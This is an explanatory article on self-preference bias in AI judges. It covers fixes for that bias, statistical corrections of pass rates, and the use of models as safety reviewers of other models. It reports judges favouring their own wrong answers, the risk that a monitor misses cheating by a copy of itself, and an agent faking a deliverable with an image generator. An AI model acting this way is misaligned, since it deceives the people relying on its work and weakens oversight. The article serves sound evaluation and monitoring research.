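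Wataoka and colleagues propose a more targeted panel, in which a judge's vote counts for less if the text is unusually predictable to that judge. They didn't test the idea, and nobody seems to have published a test since. It would require token probabilities from every judge. Weighting by raw perplexity would penalise the best judges, because a strong language model tends to have lower perplexity on almost everything. Comparing a text's perplexity with the judge's usual level would avoid that, but it could still give less weight to judges that would answer correctly themselves, because correct answers are more predictable to them.

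### Running the judgement

Authorship labels bias judges, so evaluators should remove them, along with file names, signatures and phrases such as "as a model trained by OpenAI". This takes almost no effort, but the judge may still recognise the style.

Mahbub and Feng also tried to hide the style. They had several models answer multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles and give a reason for each answer. The models then judged pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Before each judgement, another model replaced two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms.

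The table shows how often four of the judges chose the correct answer when their own answer was the wrong one.

| Judge | Original wording | Two words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 60.6% | 63.9% |

The gains are small but consistent, and human raters saw no difference in quality between the original and altered answers. Overall accuracy, which includes the pairs where the judge's own answer was right, rose for six of nine judges but fell by 2.8 points for DeepSeek V3, one of the strongest judges.

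Next, Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase the other model's answer so that both answers would be in the judge's style. They expected this to reduce self-preference further, but self-preference increased. Their explanation is that once the styles match, the judge picks the answer it agrees with, which is its own.

This result is also evidence against predictability as the main cause of self-preference. A paraphrase in the judge's own words should be more predictable to it than the original, so a judge that favoured predictable text should have become fairer. Mahbub and Feng didn't measure perplexity, so this isn't a direct test.

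A different model can rewrite the answers instead. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that giving all answers a uniform style reduced self-preference, and similar rewriting roughly halved preference leakage in one test. Rewriting adds cost, and it can change what the judge is supposed to assess, such as the quality of the prose. For code, a program can at least check that the new version still works. When Mahbub and Feng had a model restyle a judge's faulty code without changing its output, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy in preferring GPT-3.5's correct code to its own rose from 23% to 55%. But Llama had rarely recognised its own code in those comparisons even before the restyling, so hiding the author can't easily explain the improvement.

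Asking judges narrower questions can also help. Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better of two answers separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer chosen most often won. This is meant to make judges rely less on a general impression. Across the four models tested, self-preference fell by an average of 31.5%, and the judges remained about as good at spotting clearly better answers.

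Most of that average comes from LongCat, whose bias fell by 69.9%. The bias of the other three fell by only about 10% to 19%, depending on how the researchers calculated the average. The method also costs more to run. Asking judges to explain their reasoning before the verdict, a common alternative, sometimes made the bias slightly worse. On IFEval, Pombal and colleagues likewise found that more reasoning effort didn't reduce self-preference.

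### Steering a judge's internal activations

People with access to a model's weights can also try to change its preferences directly. As a model processes text, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers called activations. A steering vector is a second list that a program adds to the activations to push the model towards a certain behaviour.

Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, built steering vectors to stop Llama 3.1 8B from favouring its own news summaries over GPT-3.5's. They made some vectors by averaging the difference between the activations in unbiased and biased judgements, and others by gradient descent, adjusting each vector until it reversed biased votes. Three models from other families decided by majority which summary was better. The table shows how many of Llama's votes changed.

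| Method | Wrong votes for its own summary | Correct votes for its own summary | Correct votes for the other summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% |
| Optimised vector, authors hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Averaged vector, authors hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Optimised vector, authors shown | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| Averaged vector, authors shown | 97% | 93% | 20% |

A good correction would change only the votes in the first column. The averaged vectors made Llama vote against nearly all its own summaries, good or bad. Suppose a judge votes for its own summary 100 times and is right 60 times. With authors shown, the averaged vector would correct about 39 of the 40 wrong votes but reverse about 56 of the 60 correct ones, so the judge would become less accurate. With authors hidden, the optimised vector would do better on these votes, but it also reversed half of the correct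 votes for the other model.

Fine-tuning did much less damage, although its training data may have overlapped with the test cases. A reminder about self-preference in the prompt corrected none of the judge's wrong votes. All these results come from one small model on one task. Companies that use a judge through an API usually can't steer it.

### Correcting a pass rate

The methods so far try to make each verdict fairer. Evaluators can also accept that a judge makes mistakes, measure how often, and correct the total. To do this, they need the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of good answers it passes, and its specificity, which is the share of bad answers it fails.

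If the true share of good answers is θ, the judge passes some of the good answers and some of the bad ones:

observed pass rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct for imperfect medical tests:

θ = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 passes 70% of a model's answers. If its specificity is 0.7, the true pass rate is (0.7 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.4/0.6, or 67%. If its specificity is 0.5, the true pass rate is 0.2/0.4, or 50%.

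Now suppose the specificity is 0.7 for other models' answers but 0.5 for the judge's own, because the judge is more lenient towards itself. If the judge and a rival both get a raw score of 70%, correcting both scores with a specificity of 0.7 would put both at 67%, so they would still look equal. Correcting the judge's score to 50%, as it should be, requires a separate calibration for each model.

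### How many human labels does this take?

To measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity, people have to label a sample of answers that the judge has also marked. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive a confidence interval for the corrected score that includes the uncertainty from this sample. In one of their examples, about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 percentage points wide.

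The interval in that example is unusually narrow because the corrected score is zero, so the part below zero is cut off. For the judge with a specificity of 0.7 and a raw score of 70%, the same formula gives an interval about 17 points wide with 200 labels, split evenly between good and bad answers. Narrowing it to 10 points would take about 550 labels. If people instead labelled 550 randomly chosen test answers and ignored the judge, the interval would be only about 8 points wide.

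Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity is worth using only if both are above about 0.85, even if it can mark unlimited answers. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, though GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on an easier benchmark. The correction removed most of the bias from the judge's scores on Chatbot Arena, but the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide.

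A weaker judge could still save labour if evaluators reused its calibration for many models. Lee and colleagues show that such reuse is valid as long as the judge's error rates depend only on whether an answer is good. Self-preference violates that condition by definition, because it makes the error rates also depend on who wrote the answer.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly reuse can fail. Mistral Large judged answers that Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave to biology questions. According to the answer key, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen.

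| Method | Gemma's estimated lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Formula, one calibration for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Formula, separate calibrations | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate calibrations | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw verdicts put the wrong model ahead, and the shared calibration made the error much larger because its formula divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is zero for a judge that guesses. This denominator was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, and dividing by 0.09 turns an error of one point into an error of 11. The judge, Mistral Large, isn't related to either model, so choosing an unrelated judge doesn't remove the need for separate calibration.

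The last method in the table, PPI++, came closest to a useful answer. It starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

estimate = human pass rate in the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on all answers − judge's pass rate in the sample)

Suppose people pass 65% of the sample, while the judge passes 72% of the sample and 70% of all answers. The judge's verdicts suggest that the sample was slightly better than the rest. With λ = 0.6, the estimate is 0.65 + 0.6 × (0.70 − 0.72), or 63.8%. The method chooses λ to minimise the uncertainty, so λ is near zero if the judge is useless. In the example with 550 random labels, adding the judge would narrow the interval from about 8 points to about 6.

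PPI++ also has limits. Its interval for the biology questions excludes the true value, and every new model needs its own labels. Fiedler recommends that evaluators report the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with confidence intervals, and make weaker claims when the judge is poor or its error rates differ between models. Even small differences in error rates matter when two models are almost equal, as they were on the maths questions, where the shared calibration put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

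### Using bounds on the judge's errors

When human labels are scarce, estimates of a judge's error rates can be far off by chance. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, reduce this problem by limiting the error rates they consider. For example, if people have labelled 20 answers unsafe and the judge flagged 16 of them, its true detection rate probably lies between about 67% and 87%. Their method then searches for the combination of failure rate, detection rate and false-alarm rate that best explains all the human and judge labels, while keeping the judge's error rates within such limits.

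The researchers tested this on detecting toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers. The average squared error was up to about 9% lower than with PPI++ and similar methods, and up to about 30% lower when they also estimated separate error rates for answers on which the judge was more confident and those on which it was less confident. Because squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, the largest reductions are equivalent to adding about 10% and 40% more human labels.

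If the limits are wrong, the estimate is biased, and collecting more verdicts from the judge won't fix it. Shen and colleagues show mathematically that when failures are rare, an error in the false-alarm rate shifts the estimate far more than an equally large error in the detection rate. If 5% of answers are unsafe, it shifts the estimate 19 times as much.

### Calibration on older models

In 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* tested whether an automated judge calibrated on older models would work for newer ones. The centre runs the Remote Labor Index, in which AI agents do real freelance projects, such as floor plans and advertising videos, and people decide whether a client would accept the result. It built the judge, set a single threshold so that the judge's overall pass rate for four earlier models matched the human one, and then applied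 the judge to two newer models.

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge overestimated GPT-5.5 by a factor of 2.9 and Opus 4.8 by a factor of 2.3, but it still ranked the models in nearly the right order (rank correlation 0.90).

These figures show that the judge's specificity was lower for GPT-5.5 than for the earlier models. Even if all its passes for the earlier models were mistakes, it accepted at most about 3% of their unacceptable projects. For GPT-5.5, even if it accepted every good project, it also accepted at least 12% of the unacceptable ones. Calculating the old calibration more precisely would not fix this.

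The Center for AI Safety blames the error on the judge's poor command of professional software, and the trial doesn't show that familiarity caused it. For example, GPT-5.5 faked an architectural picture with an image generator, and a judge would have had to open the 3D model to notice. But the result matters for any method that depends on calibration, because people usually most want to evaluate new models. An old calibration may still be good enough for ranking models, but absolute claims need new human labels.

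### Does correcting for predictability remove real quality?

Evaluators should remove only the part of perplexity's effect on a model judge's scores that exceeds its effect on human scores. Removing the whole effect would also raise the scores of garbled and confused writing, which has high perplexity.

Suppose that, on a scale of 1 to 10, human marks fall by 0.5 points for each unit increase in a text's log-perplexity, while a judge's marks fall by 1.2. Adding back all 1.2 points per unit would treat garbled text as if it were clear, so the correction should add back only the difference of 0.7, which leaves the judge with the same penalty as people. Likelihood-based mitigation has a similar aim, and *Beyond the Surface* applies the same principle to self-preference by subtracting trusted judgements of quality from the judge's scores.

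This correction depends on good human judgements and would not remove people's own bias towards predictable text. An answer key or a program that runs the code is a better standard where one exists.

A judge's preference for its own answers can't be removed completely either. Mahbub and Feng point out that a judge will always tend to agree with an answer it gave itself, and that preventing this would mean separating its verdicts from its beliefs about what is correct. A more realistic goal is to keep the judge from relying too heavily on its prior beliefs.

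### When a model reviews another model's work for safety

Developers use models to check other models' work for security holes, cheating and other unsafe behaviour. Self-preference is more dangerous here than on a leaderboard because it can lead a model to approve something harmful. Mahbub and Feng warn that a model set to detect cheating by a copy of itself may miss it. They found that stronger models were better judges overall but had more trouble rejecting their own wrong answers.

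The reviewer should come from a different model family than the model it reviews, and developers should measure its detection rate separately for each model it reviews. Measuring this rate is difficult because unsafe behaviour is usually rare. If 1% of outputs are unsafe, a random sample of 200 will contain about two, too few to estimate a detection rate. Developers can plant known failures instead, but these have to resemble the reviewed model's own failures. Failures written by people or another model may be easier for a related reviewer to spot than the mistakes it shares with the reviewed model.

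Each output still needs a reliable check, because a corrected pass rate can show that about 1% of the outputs are unsafe but not which ones. One option is to have three reviewers check each output and send it to a person if any of them objects. If each reviewer catches 80% of unsafe outputs and falsely flags 5% of safe ones, and their mistakes are independent, the three together will catch 99% of unsafe outputs, but people will also have to look at 14% of the safe ones. A majority vote would reduce that 14% to 0.7% but catch only 90% of the unsafe outputs. If the reviewers share blind spots, both rules will catch fewer unsafe outputs.

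Some methods for making judges fairer could backfire in safety reviews. Paraphrasing an output might remove the detail that reveals a problem, so at least one reviewer should see the original. Steering a reviewer also seems unwise while it still reverses so many correct verdicts.

### When someone is accused of using AI

The difference between a corrected total and a correct verdict is even more important in accusations of AI authorship. Suppose 50 of 1,000 students had a chatbot write their essays, and a detector has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9. It would flag 45 of those 50 students and 95 of the other 950, or 14% of all students. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives the true rate, (0.14 + 0.9 − 1)/0.8 = 0.05. But if the university punished everyone flagged, about two thirds of them would be innocent.

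A detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would flag only one innocent student in this class. But a rate measured on blog posts or news doesn't necessarily apply to legal prose, a rigid report format or essays in another language. Before relying on a score, an institution should test the detector on human writing of the same kind, preferably written before chatbots were common. It should also search online for the flagged passage. A match could reveal a quotation or ordinary plagiarism, which is a different accusation from using AI.

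A second detector adds less evidence than it seems to, because both detectors may react to the same unusual feature of the text, as Claude and Pangram may have done with "The Serpent in the Grove".

A score should only be a reason to look further. Drafts, version histories, notes and a conversation about the work provide evidence that doesn't depend on how predictable the final text is. But people can fake drafts. Honest writers also don't always keep them, so a missing draft shouldn't count as proof either. The accused person should be able to see the evidence and respond before anyone decides.
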